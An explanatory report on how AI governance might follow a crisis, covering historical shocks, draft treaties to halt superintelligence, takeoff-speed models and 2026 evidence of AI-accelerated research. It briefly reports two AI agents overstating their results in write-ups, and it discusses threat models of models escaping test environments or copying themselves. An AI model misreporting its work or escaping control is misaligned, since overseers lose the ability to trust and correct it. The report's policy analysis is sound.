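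After the 2008 financial crisis, rescue money came within weeks, while rules that imposed costs on banks took years. One set of those rules, Basel III, made banks fund more of their business with shareholders' money, which reduces the risk of collapse but can lower profits. During COVID-19, governments again provided money first and settled rules that imposed costs later.

Countries outside the negotiations had little influence. Poorer economies suffered from a crisis that began in rich ones, but institutions dominated by rich countries wrote most of the new rules. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that countries that do not prepare for an AI crisis could likewise have rules imposed on them.

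### A cyberattack that ended in hours

On 12 May 2017 a program called WannaCry began to spread, locking the files on each computer it infected and demanding payment. Within a day it had reached more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries. It disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England, forced them to cancel appointments, and cost the health service £92 million. One estimate put the worldwide cost at about $8 billion.

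Before locking files, WannaCry tried to contact an unregistered web address, and it stopped if it got an answer. A security researcher found the address in the code and registered it that day, which halted the spread. In March, Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw that WannaCry exploited, but many organisations had not installed it.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had opened the year before, coordinated the national response because hospitals and companies trusted its expertise. Specialists shared much of the useful information through informal contacts. Britain later centralised its handling of cyberattacks and added them to its main emergency system.

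Governments achieved much less together. The United States and several allies did not publicly blame North Korea until December, seven months after the attack. A UN expert group had already endorsed the principle that states should not attack essential services such as hospitals in its 2015 report, though Wilkinson and colleagues credit WannaCry with helping to clarify it. The group's successor failed to agree on a report in June 2017, weeks after the attack. The Chatham House paper acknowledges that WannaCry produced little international governance and attributes this to the lack of any institution responsible for the problem.

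Other reasons probably mattered too. The danger had passed before diplomats could have met. The attackers had also used a hacking tool that leaked from the US National Security Agency, so strict rules on such tools would have required the American government to give up something it valued. An AI incident that engineers contained within a day could similarly lead to better security in many countries but no agreement among them.

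### Crises that led to little

Both lists come mainly from famous crises, so a fair test should include shocks after which states agreed on little. The ratings below are judgements, and some are debatable.

| Crisis | Existing institution | Clear cause | Serious harm abroad | Aligned politics | Ready response | Main international result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | Voluntary guidelines |
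| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Little | No | Partly | Non-binding action plan |
| WannaCry, 2017 | No | After months | Yes | No | For the software only | Discussion of existing norms |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | Partly | Fast funding, late treaty |

Favourable politics is the only condition missing from all four cases, but this finding is nearly circular, because the main evidence that governments' interests did not align is that they failed to agree. The condition is more useful if people apply it before negotiations start, by asking which governments can block a measure and what each would have to give up under it.

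Some of the other conditions are not essential. The ozone negotiators finished before scientists had proved what caused the ozone hole. Syria denied the chemical attack that led to its disarmament. The attacks of 11 September 2001 mostly harmed one country, yet the Security Council voted unanimously for new duties within weeks. Wilkinson and colleagues think durable rules are most likely when a crisis hurts all the major powers equally, but sympathy for one powerful victim, or fear of it, can also produce fast decisions.

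A more basic weakness of the method is that researchers have looked closely at only a handful of crises, which they chose knowing how each had turned out. Five conditions that can each be present or absent make 32 combinations, so with so few cases almost any sensible list can be made to fit. Wilkinson and colleagues explain the success of 2008 with a different set of four conditions, which includes equal harm, and list five in their conclusion. Nobody has counted the shocks that met the conditions but were forgotten because nothing followed. The lists are therefore useful for spotting what is missing before a crisis, but not for estimating how likely an agreement is.

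### How AI measures up

AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had almost thirty years of experience when Chernobyl exploded. The United Nations has created a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue, but neither can inspect a company or give it orders. Several countries have AI safety or security institutes that test models and cooperate with one another. These are the nearest thing to a trusted technical body, though many depend on developers for access.

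The cause of an AI disaster may be hard to establish. Suppose an AI agent shuts down a payment network. Investigators would have to find out whether the model had ignored its instructions, a user had given it bad ones, or an attacker had taken control. The best evidence would often be in the private records of the company that built or ran the system, which might face lawsuits. Governments took seven months to name the culprit behind WannaCry, and they could easily spend as long arguing over an AI system that its own developers do not fully understand.

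Harm across borders is more likely, because companies in many countries use the same few models and a fault could affect them all at once. But the most informative warning might be a laboratory test in which a model tries to escape and harms nobody. Foreign governments would then have to take another country's evidence seriously without having suffered any damage.

Political alignment is the weakest point. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the United States has no incentive to limit its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept outside access to its models' weights and training. Many other countries care more about getting access to advanced AI than about restricting it. A bad enough crisis could change these positions, but it could also convince a government that it must get ahead of its rivals before the next crisis.

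Only some responses are ready. Governments already know how to share warnings, fund cyber defences and restrict chip exports, and drafts of much stricter agreements exist. But there are no proven tools for checking how every large data centre in a rival country uses its chips without seeing secrets. There is also no reliable way to make a very capable AI system safe, so diplomats have no finished technical solution to adopt, like the substitutes industry developed for ozone-destroying chemicals.

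In the first days, governments would probably have trouble settling how to describe the crisis and who has the authority to respond. A company might call an AI's escape attempt a software fault while a politician calls it a foreign attack, and each description would lead officials towards a different remedy. It is also unclear in most countries who could order a private company to stop a training run. A government that cannot stop its own companies quickly will struggle to promise other governments that it will.

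### What could be ready beforehand

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to write "off-the-shelf" agreements now. The drafters would settle the scope, main duties and wording, and leave the parts that depend on the crisis adjustable. They would also divide the text into modules, so leaders could adopt rules on biological weapons, for example, without waiting for rules on finance.

The paper's example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which cut the use of hydrofluorocarbons, chemicals used for cooling that also warm the climate. A draft was ready years before governments agreed, which shows that an old text can be useful when the politics change. But countries had made the first proposals in 2009, so having a draft did not make the politics change quickly.

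Under the Chatham House proposal, governments could put off disputes about enforcement and cost-sharing until the approval stage. That would make drafting easier, but the World Health Organization's members tried something similar with the Pandemic Agreement, and the annex they postponed still prevents anyone from signing it. A text that leaves out the hardest question may only look finished. Drafters could at least write two or three complete answers to that question, so that leaders could choose one instead of having to invent one.

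**Agreed triggers.** Governments could decide in advance which events would trigger a measure. Shortly after the 2024 US election, the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in TIME. The United States, China and any other countries that joined would promise to halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. National AI safety institutes would judge when AI had reached that point. Developers could continue if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control of their model was below, say, 0.002 percent a year, a figure the proposal compares to the limit for nuclear reactors.

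A conditional promise is easier to make because it requires nothing of a state on the day it signs. But nobody can measure the chance of losing control of an AI system to anything like that precision. The institutes might also disagree, and a government with a large AI industry would have strong reason to press its own institute to wait. Banking has a trigger that works better. Since the financial crisis, regulators have scored the largest banks, and a bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital. Regulators can calculate the score from information that banks have to report. An AI trigger would need something similarly easy to measure, such as the computing power used in training or an agreed set of test results, even if it captured the danger less well.

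**Crisis channels.** The United States and China have already agreed to set up a line for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. They did so during Chinese president Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, which Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* dates to 23–25 September 2026. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The White House called AI "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for it, while the Chinese statement said "AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

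No catastrophe forced the two governments to do this, which suggests that modest preparation is possible without one. But *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) pointed out that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that each side should be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its own models. On 17 November, 53 days after the White House announcement, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had publicly said who would staff the line or what would follow an alert. If they haven't decided, an official who receives a warning at night might not know whom to contact.

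The dialogue could also be used to draft rules. Bessent said it would cover how to assess advanced models before release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A commentary in the Chinese financial outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), suggested that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. If they agreed on this, they would have a shared set of tests that a later treaty could use as its trigger.

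**National institutes with emergency powers.** Wilkinson and colleagues propose giving AI safety institutes a formal role in crises as well as research. A specified event would activate powers to demand data quickly, temporarily restrict a system's operation and contact foreign counterparts. Teams from several countries could investigate together, as medical teams do in outbreaks, which would make it harder for any one government to dismiss the findings. Wilkinson and colleagues also want courts and the public to be able to scrutinise these powers. Such scrutiny is important because many governments used the vague counter-terrorism duties of 2001 against their opponents.

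Money is another obstacle. When Britain announced its institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years. That is less than major AI companies spend in a week, according to the Chatham House paper. An institute that has to borrow computers and expertise from the companies it investigates would have little independent authority in a crisis.

**Verification tools** may be the most important thing to prepare, because engineers cannot build them during a week of emergency talks. Useful tools would include chips that report their location, ways to tell whether a data centre is training a new model or only running an existing one, and reliable ways to shut systems down. Governments could test these on a few data centres now and learn how much secret information the tools reveal.

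*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a more speculative tool, in which states would design their AI agents to follow instructions unless doing so would break a chosen treaty. An agent might, for example, refuse to attack a power grid that the treaty protects. This could reduce the need to monitor each action the agents take. But a government would still want proof that its rival was using only treaty-following agents, and getting that proof could require inspections as intrusive as the monitoring. The proposal also deals mainly with how states use AI agents, so it would not replace a limit on training more capable ones.

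### A complete draft for stopping superintelligence

The most detailed draft agreement available is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, published it in November 2025. The agreement would stop development of AI much more capable than people at all mental tasks until developers could build it safely, which might take decades. Countries could keep using existing AI.

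The United States and China would lead a coalition and form the first executive council, where either could veto a decision. A technical body under the council would run the system. The main limit depends on how many arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approved methods only, with American and Chinese inspectors on site who must both consent |
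| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |

The ban sets a strict limit on training compute. DeepSeek-V3, a well-known Chinese model released in late 2024, used about three times the limit, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. The draft restricts how much further training developers could give these models, but it does not try to recall them, because anyone can download some of them.

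To make cheating harder, each country would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to find its AI chips and move them into declared, monitored sites. The rule would cover any group of chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries could request surprise inspections, protect whistleblowers and, as a last resort, use sabotage or military force against a project that broke the rules. The draft would also restrict research into better training methods, which Scher and colleagues admit is controversial. They cite an estimate that such research cuts the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, so a limit on computing alone would become less effective over time.

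That estimate also shows how quickly a prepared text can go out of date. If it is right, a developer in late 2025 could match DeepSeek-V3 while staying within the 10²⁴ limit, even though DeepSeek-V3 had needed three times that much computing a year earlier. Scher and colleagues set the limit low partly for this reason. They also let the head of the technical body change it immediately in an emergency, for thirty days, after which the council would have to agree. This procedure would help only once the agreement was in force, so somebody would have to keep revising the draft until then.

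Scher and colleagues believe no government would accept all this today, so they describe six stages as one possible path rather than a recommendation. The path starts with a joint American and Chinese declaration, early tracking of chips, and research on verification. The two governments would then open secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems, and notify each other of large training runs. After that, they would negotiate the limits and test ways to check how chips are used. The full agreement would take effect in the fourth stage. The last two stages would be for solving the safety problems and then developing superintelligence carefully.

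The incident line announced in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage. The plan has no dates, though, and much of the slow technical work comes before the treaty. If an AI crisis came while countries were still at the beginning of the plan, they could sign the draft quickly but might be unable to enforce it.

Even people who want the same ban disagree about how to govern it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training limits and 120-day deadline for chips. But it would create a new agency with a fifteen-member council that normally decides by majority, so the other members could outvote the United States and China. Majority voting might allow faster decisions once the agency existed, but it would make the two most important countries less likely to join. Governments would have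 to settle this choice before anything else, even if they started from a prepared draft.

### Would prepared rules survive the crisis?

The AI policy writer Anton Leicht doubts that international rules designed in advance will work. Leicht thinks that no major AI power has much reason to want an agreement the others could accept, and that supporters of such rules wrongly assume a well-designed text could satisfy every government. Smaller countries have little to bargain with, and many have not grasped how important AI is. When the United States proposed sorting countries into tiers of access to its best AI chips, few governments fought hard for a better tier.

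His most interesting argument is that early compromises lose relevance because governments keep changing their minds about what AI is. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law on product safety. Once AI became politically important, national leaders took over from the specialists, reopened agreed points and almost let the law fail. A treaty that diplomats negotiated to address fake videos and lost jobs could fail in the same way once presidents started to worry about weapons.

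Leicht expects leaders to make narrow deals late at night, under pressure, after something has gone wrong. He knows this can end badly, and cites the 1919 Treaty of Versailles, whose negotiators disregarded expert advice because they wanted to punish Germany. His preferred model is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which addressed one danger from one country and won Chinese and Russian support, although the deal did not last.

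Still, drafts that governments don't want now may be the only ones available when incentives shift. Scher and colleagues defend their own draft this way, arguing that leaders will need prepared measures once they decide to act. There is some historical support for this, since the Chernobyl conventions and the Security Council's 2001 order both drew on texts that few governments had been willing to make binding beforehand.

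Leicht largely accepts this. He wants experts to keep proposals "in the drawer", as long as these are short, use language that officials already know, and let leaders take one part without the rest. So he disagrees with the institute mainly about what to draft. The institute's text is hard to divide, because its training limit depends on knowing where the chips are and on restricting research. A crisis meeting could adopt some pieces alone, such as a register of large data centres, advance notice of big training runs, or a ninety-day halt while investigators work. Inspectors would need a register before they could enforce a rule against building more dangerous models, though the register itself would not stop anyone from building one.

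## How long an AI takeoff might last

Whether governments could set up even a register of data centres in time depends on how quickly AI is changing when they start. Forecasts of a takeoff's length range from a few months to many years. Forecasters disagree mainly about what happens once AI does the work of improving AI. Since November 2026, they have had some direct evidence from inside a leading company.

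### How AI could speed up its own development

AI companies improve their models by using more computing power, which requires chips, buildings and electricity. They also improve the software, meaning the training methods, the data and the ways of using a finished model. People do this by thinking of ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. If AI could do all of that, every improvement would give the company better AI researchers, or let it run more of them on the same chips, so it could find the next improvement sooner.

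Progress might not keep accelerating. Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more effort. They also need computing power to test their ideas. If AI's growing research ability outweighed these obstacles, better software alone would keep AI progress accelerating. This is called a *software intelligence explosion*.

Some early writers thought an AI takeoff could be over very quickly. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that it might last "months or years, or days or seconds", drawing on evidence from chess programs, human evolution and economic growth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered days or weeks plausible in 2014. Recent forecasters can use data on how fast modern AI software improves, and they mostly give estimates in months or years.

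### One model, worked through

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, built a simple mathematical model of the process. The model starts when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast as a person. It assumes that computing power stays fixed and that people never hold up the work, so the company does not pause to understand what its AI has done, check that it is safe or take legal advice.

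The model follows a single quantity, *S*, the level of the software. *S* doubles when the company can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same chips, or when it makes an equally useful gain in the AI's ability or speed. Two equations describe how *S* grows:

research input = labour^α × computing power^(1−α)

growth of *S* per unit of time = constant × (research input)^λ × *S*^(1−β)

The exponent α gives the weight of labour compared with experiments. The exponent λ is below 1 because researchers who work in parallel get in one another's way. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements become harder to find.

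Since AI does all the research, labour rises in proportion to *S*. With computing power fixed, the percentage growth rate of *S* is then proportional to *S*^(λα−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the one before. Davidson and Houlden rewrite this with two numbers that are easier to estimate:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here *p* equals λα and is the number of times the pace of progress doubles if the company suddenly doubles its parallel research labour. The more important number is *r*, the returns to research. It equals λα/β and is the number of times the software doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. If *r* is above 1, the exponent in the formula is negative and each doubling takes less time than the last. If *r* is exactly 1, each doubling takes the same time, and if it is below 1, each takes longer.

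If *r* stayed above 1, the equations would make the software infinitely good within a finite time. Davidson and Houlden prevent this by adding a ceiling: they subtract a fixed amount from *r* at every doubling, so that *r* reaches zero when the software can improve no further.

This example uses their median values. Software has recently doubled about every three months, and they estimate that full automation would immediately make progress eight times as fast. The first doubling therefore takes three eighths of a month, or 11.4 days. With *r* at 1.2 and *p* at 0.3, the exponent is 0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1) = −0.05. Since 2^−0.05 is about 0.966, the second doubling takes 3.4 percent less time than the first. The median ceiling is 11 years of AI progress at the recent rate. If software supplies half of that progress and doubles every three months, the ceiling is 88 doublings away and *r* falls by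 about 0.014 with each doubling.

| Doubling | Value of *r* at its start | Days it takes | Days since full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.200 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| 2 | 1.186 | 11.0 | 22.4 |
| 3 | 1.173 | 10.7 | 33.1 |
| 4 | 1.159 | 10.3 | 43.5 |
| 5 | 1.145 | 10.1 | 53.5 |

In less than eight weeks, the software becomes 32 times as good as it was when automation began, which would have taken fifteen months at the old pace. If the calculation continues, each doubling takes less time than the last until about the fifth month, when a doubling takes 8.6 days. Then *r* drops below 1 and doublings start to take longer. The software doubles about 35 times in the first year, which is equal to a little over four years of overall AI progress at the recent rate.

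Most of that speed comes from the initial eightfold jump. If the doublings had stayed at 11.4 days, there would still have been 32 in the year. In this middle case, the feedback loop mainly keeps the jump from fading rather than producing an explosion. A lower *r* would let it fade. If *r* started at 0.6, the second doubling would take 15 percent longer than the first, and the company would make only about a year and a half of progress in the first year.

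Because every input is uncertain, Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations, drawing values from wide ranges: 2 to 32 for the initial speed-up, 0.4 to 3.6 for *r*, 0.15 to 0.6 for *p*, and 6 to 16 years of progress for the ceiling. In about 60 percent of the simulations, at least three years of AI progress fit into one year. In about 20 percent, at least ten years did. They put the chance of three years' progress within four months at about 40 percent. For scale, they note that OpenAI took three years to get from GPT-2, which wrote passable paragraphs, to the first ChatGPT, and another three to reach o3, which reasons through problems step by step. A takeoff would begin with AI that already equals expert researchers, so three more years of progress could take it well beyond people in many fields.

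### Where the inputs come from

The estimate of *r* depends on a chain of judgements. It starts from computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling in the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden raise this to 2.8 because efficient training also produces more capable models, and to 4 to include improvements that companies make after the main training run. They then lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments would not grow, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer find easy gains by designing algorithms for ever larger machines. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 because improvements would be harder to find by 2030. Slightly different adjustments could easily produce an estimate below 1.

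Davidson and Houlden deliberately chose a low figure, an eightfold speed-up, from several estimates. Five AI researchers were surveyed, and their overall guesses imply that software would progress about 10 times as fast. Their separate judgments of each source of improvement imply 28 times. Davidson and Houlden's own equations give 15. They chose 8 partly because less capable AI will already have found some of the easy improvements by the time full automation arrives.

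The ceiling is the least certain input. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10²⁸ arithmetic operations, while a human brain may perform about 10²⁴ in a lifetime of learning. On those figures, training could become ten thousand times more efficient before AI learns as efficiently as people do. They raise the ceiling further to allow for better data and for algorithms that a brain could not run, but admit that this involves a fair amount of guesswork.

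Some of the forecast's assumptions make the takeoff too slow and others make it too fast. A company would probably keep adding chips during a takeoff, which would speed it up. But it might also pause to inspect what its AI was building, which the forecast leaves out. In the median case, a single two-month safety review would take as long as the first five doublings, so this omission matters as much as anything in the equations.

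### From automated coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, best known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a longer stretch of the same process in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The simulation begins while people still do most of the research, and it lets computing power grow. It tracks several milestones. An *automated coder* could replace a company's entire programming staff. A *superhuman AI researcher* could replace the other researchers too, because it would match the best of them at *research taste*, the skill of choosing what to study and learning from the results. *Superintelligence* would exceed the best humans at virtually all mental tasks, by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional.

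Research taste matters most late in the simulation. Once AI writes all the code, writing it faster helps less and less, because experiments still have to wait for chips. Better taste lets a company learn more from each experiment. In the fastest simulated takeoffs, better taste is enough to make each doubling of AI's abilities quicker than the last, and superintelligence arrives months after the superhuman researcher. In the slowest takeoffs, progress stalls until the company gets more computing power.

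Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 30 percent chance that AI would go from automated coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60 percent chance that it would take under three. With his inputs, the simulation had produced 26 and 43 percent. He raised the second figure because the simulation leaves out the possibility that AI will also speed up chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy. His estimate therefore depends heavily on intuition. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that he trusted the model less on the speed of a takeoff than on the date when one might begin.

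These odds are for a takeoff timed from when AI automates coding, when people may still be better at choosing research directions. A takeoff timed from when AI matches experts at research as a whole would be shorter. How much shorter depends on how far AI's skill at choosing research directions lags behind its coding.

The group has changed its forecasts several times since. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The takeoff would therefore start earlier, but it would not be much shorter. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lowered the probability of very fast takeoffs, because earlier forecasts had left out the time a company needs to retrain its models before it benefits from a better algorithm. Halstead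 also set a six-month minimum in a quarter of his simulated takeoffs to allow for unforeseen delays. All three now forecast what would happen if AI companies went as fast as was technically feasible, so any deliberate slowdown would add time.

### Why a takeoff could take longer

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold AI researchers back. They doubt that a software intelligence explosion could improve algorithms by more than roughly tenfold, whereas Davidson and Houlden expect at least several successive tenfold improvements.

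Forecasters disagree about how well extra thinking can replace experiments. In Davidson and Houlden's equations, a hundredfold increase in labour always raises research input tenfold, even if the company buys no more chips. Economists call this an *elasticity of substitution* of 1 between labour and computing power. If the elasticity were 0.5 instead, and labour and computing power were equally important at the start, extra labour alone could never more than double research input. This would be true even with a billion AI researchers, because nearly all of them would be waiting for experiments to finish. Nobody has measured this elasticity well for AI research, and a modest change in it could make a takeoff last years instead of months.

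The shortage may be less severe than that. AI researchers could choose their experiments more carefully, run smaller ones and catch bugs before they waste a large run. Human researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* thought that with a tenth of their computing power they would work only 40 percent more slowly. Davidson and Houlden also point out that the most informative experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Companies have never been able to do many of these, because the biggest runs have grown along with the supply of chips, yet software has still improved quickly. But the interviewees were guessing about conditions they had not worked under, and no company has yet had hundreds of times more research labour for the same number of machines.

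Retraining could also slow a takeoff. Large training runs can take months, so a company that wanted a new generation of AI every few weeks would have to use some of its efficiency gains to shorten its runs. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model that accounted for retraining and still found that three years of progress would probably fit into one year.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on AI's abilities. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence.

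Their argument is strong for most of the economy. A hospital that buys a better AI system still has to retrain its staff, satisfy regulators and decide who is responsible for mistakes. If the danger is that people come to depend on AI so much that they can no longer switch it off, slow adoption would give governments more time. The argument is weaker for AI companies, which can put a new model to work on their own research the same day. Slow adoption also would not hold back AI that copied itself out of a laboratory. Governments could therefore face rapid technical change while the economy changes slowly.

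### AI research at Anthropic in 2026

Until recently, almost all of this was theory. Between August and October 2026, staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They interviewed about fifteen employees and saw internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

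The public evidence comes mainly from an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on a version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR thought the earlier figures for Anthropic might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to tests less than its competitors do.

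METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration at the time of the study, though it thought other causes had contributed more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. The researchers also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the material could help other developers go faster.

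Researchers would have to work much faster to double the pace of overall progress. Ajeya Cotra, who is on METR's staff but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence, works through the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Software is only one source of progress, so it must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times as fast given uncertainty about AI's share. Software research depends on both labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's estimate to around ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve times.

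The match is less impressive than it looks. Lifland and colleagues wrote in August that Anthropic employees probably overestimated how much AI helped their coding. The average answer in an April survey was a fourfold speed-up, but Kokotajlo's estimate in August was only twofold. Cotra's calculation also relies on labour substituting for computing power as easily as Davidson and Houlden assume, so it cannot settle that dispute.

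However, METR's main estimate is some evidence against the most severe version of the computing shortage. If AI alone has made overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, and software used to supply half of all progress, then software is now improving about 2.4 times as fast as before. With an elasticity of 0.5, extra labour could at most have doubled the pace of software improvement. This argument fails if METR's figure is even slightly too high, and a bottleneck that has not yet slowed research could still do so later.

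Few forecasters had expected so large an effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who has written widely on the speed of AI progress, expected a speedup from AI of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz also points out that the released models alone could show one large jump, with Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged trend. A single jump would be much weaker evidence of a feedback loop. The case for continuing acceleration rests partly on models that Anthropic had not released, which makes it harder for governments to follow progress.

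### What AI still could not do

METR also measures *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model succeeds at 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, compared with about an hour for the best models of March 2025.

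This is very fast growth, but a steady doubling time would not by itself show that AI was speeding up its own development. In a software intelligence explosion, the doubling time should keep falling, and there may be some sign of this. The AI Futures Project put the doubling time at 5.5 months until April 2026, when Kokotajlo lowered his estimate to 4 months and Lifland lowered his to 4.5. They did so partly because METR had revised its method, so the change is hard to interpret.

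Tasks with checkable answers also suit the way companies train AI. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and the training process strengthens whatever leads to success. This works well in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, which may take months to prove right or wrong. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its researchers, who found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Kapoor said the weak results on open-ended work did not surprise him. He and his co-authors see a "growing chasm" between such work and tasks that a computer can check.

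Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested more directly whether AI could invent something new. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents had to find a training method as good as one that people had recently published, which the agents had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the method, so their results are weak evidence of AI's ability to invent.

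One training method is a small sample, but Epoch found similar shortcomings in everyday work. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

The results from METR and Epoch can both be right. A company could double the pace of progress by having AI write the code, run the experiments and find the bugs while people supply most of the ideas. Davidson and Houlden's calculation begins at full automation, which also requires AI to have good ideas and to notice when its own results are wrong. On this evidence a takeoff had probably not begun by late 2026, although AI was already doing much of the work that would lead up to one.

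AI might acquire the missing skills soon. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026), published after METR's study of Anthropic, forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. It gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would exceed top human experts at virtually all mental tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028. The November forecasts draw on several rough methods, most of which extend recent trends, and the forecasters warned that they had published in a hurry and might have made errors.

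These forecasts are mostly about when a takeoff would begin, but some people have also estimated how long it would last. Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model by Tom Davidson in which superintelligence arrives in about a year if better software alone can keep progress accelerating. Cotra reaches a similar figure by assuming that the speed-up at Anthropic compounds. Both estimates depend on progress continuing to accelerate, which one year of data from one company cannot confirm.

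Such estimates can change quickly, as the AI Futures Project's have. *AI 2027* described a takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which would stretch the takeoff to about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July they thought 75 percent was more accurate. In November they concluded from METR's report that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario.

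## Whether a clear warning would come early enough

A three-year takeoff would still leave states little time if they took two years to notice it. The time they have to agree starts with a visible shock, but a takeoff could begin without one, inside a few companies with commercial reasons to keep their progress secret. A shock might also come so early that it seems unrelated to superintelligence, or too late for anyone to act on it.

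### Which shocks would come when

| Kind of shock | Invented example | Most likely timing |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from misuse | Criminals use an AI agent to shut down a power grid | Before a takeoff |
| Brief loss of control | An agent leaves its test environment and breaks into another company's servers | Before a takeoff or at its start |
| Lasting loss of control | A model copies itself to thousands of computers and nobody can remove it | Late |
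| Startling capability | An AI designs a weapon that experts had thought was decades away | Any stage, with the most extreme cases late |
| Published evidence of AI-accelerated research | An audit finds that AI has tripled a company's rate of progress | At the start or shortly before |

Criminals can do serious damage with AI that is far less capable than expert researchers, because they can choose the target and make the plan themselves. Misuse is therefore the shock most likely to come years before a takeoff. But states would learn the least about a takeoff from it, since the obvious lesson is to stop the criminals.

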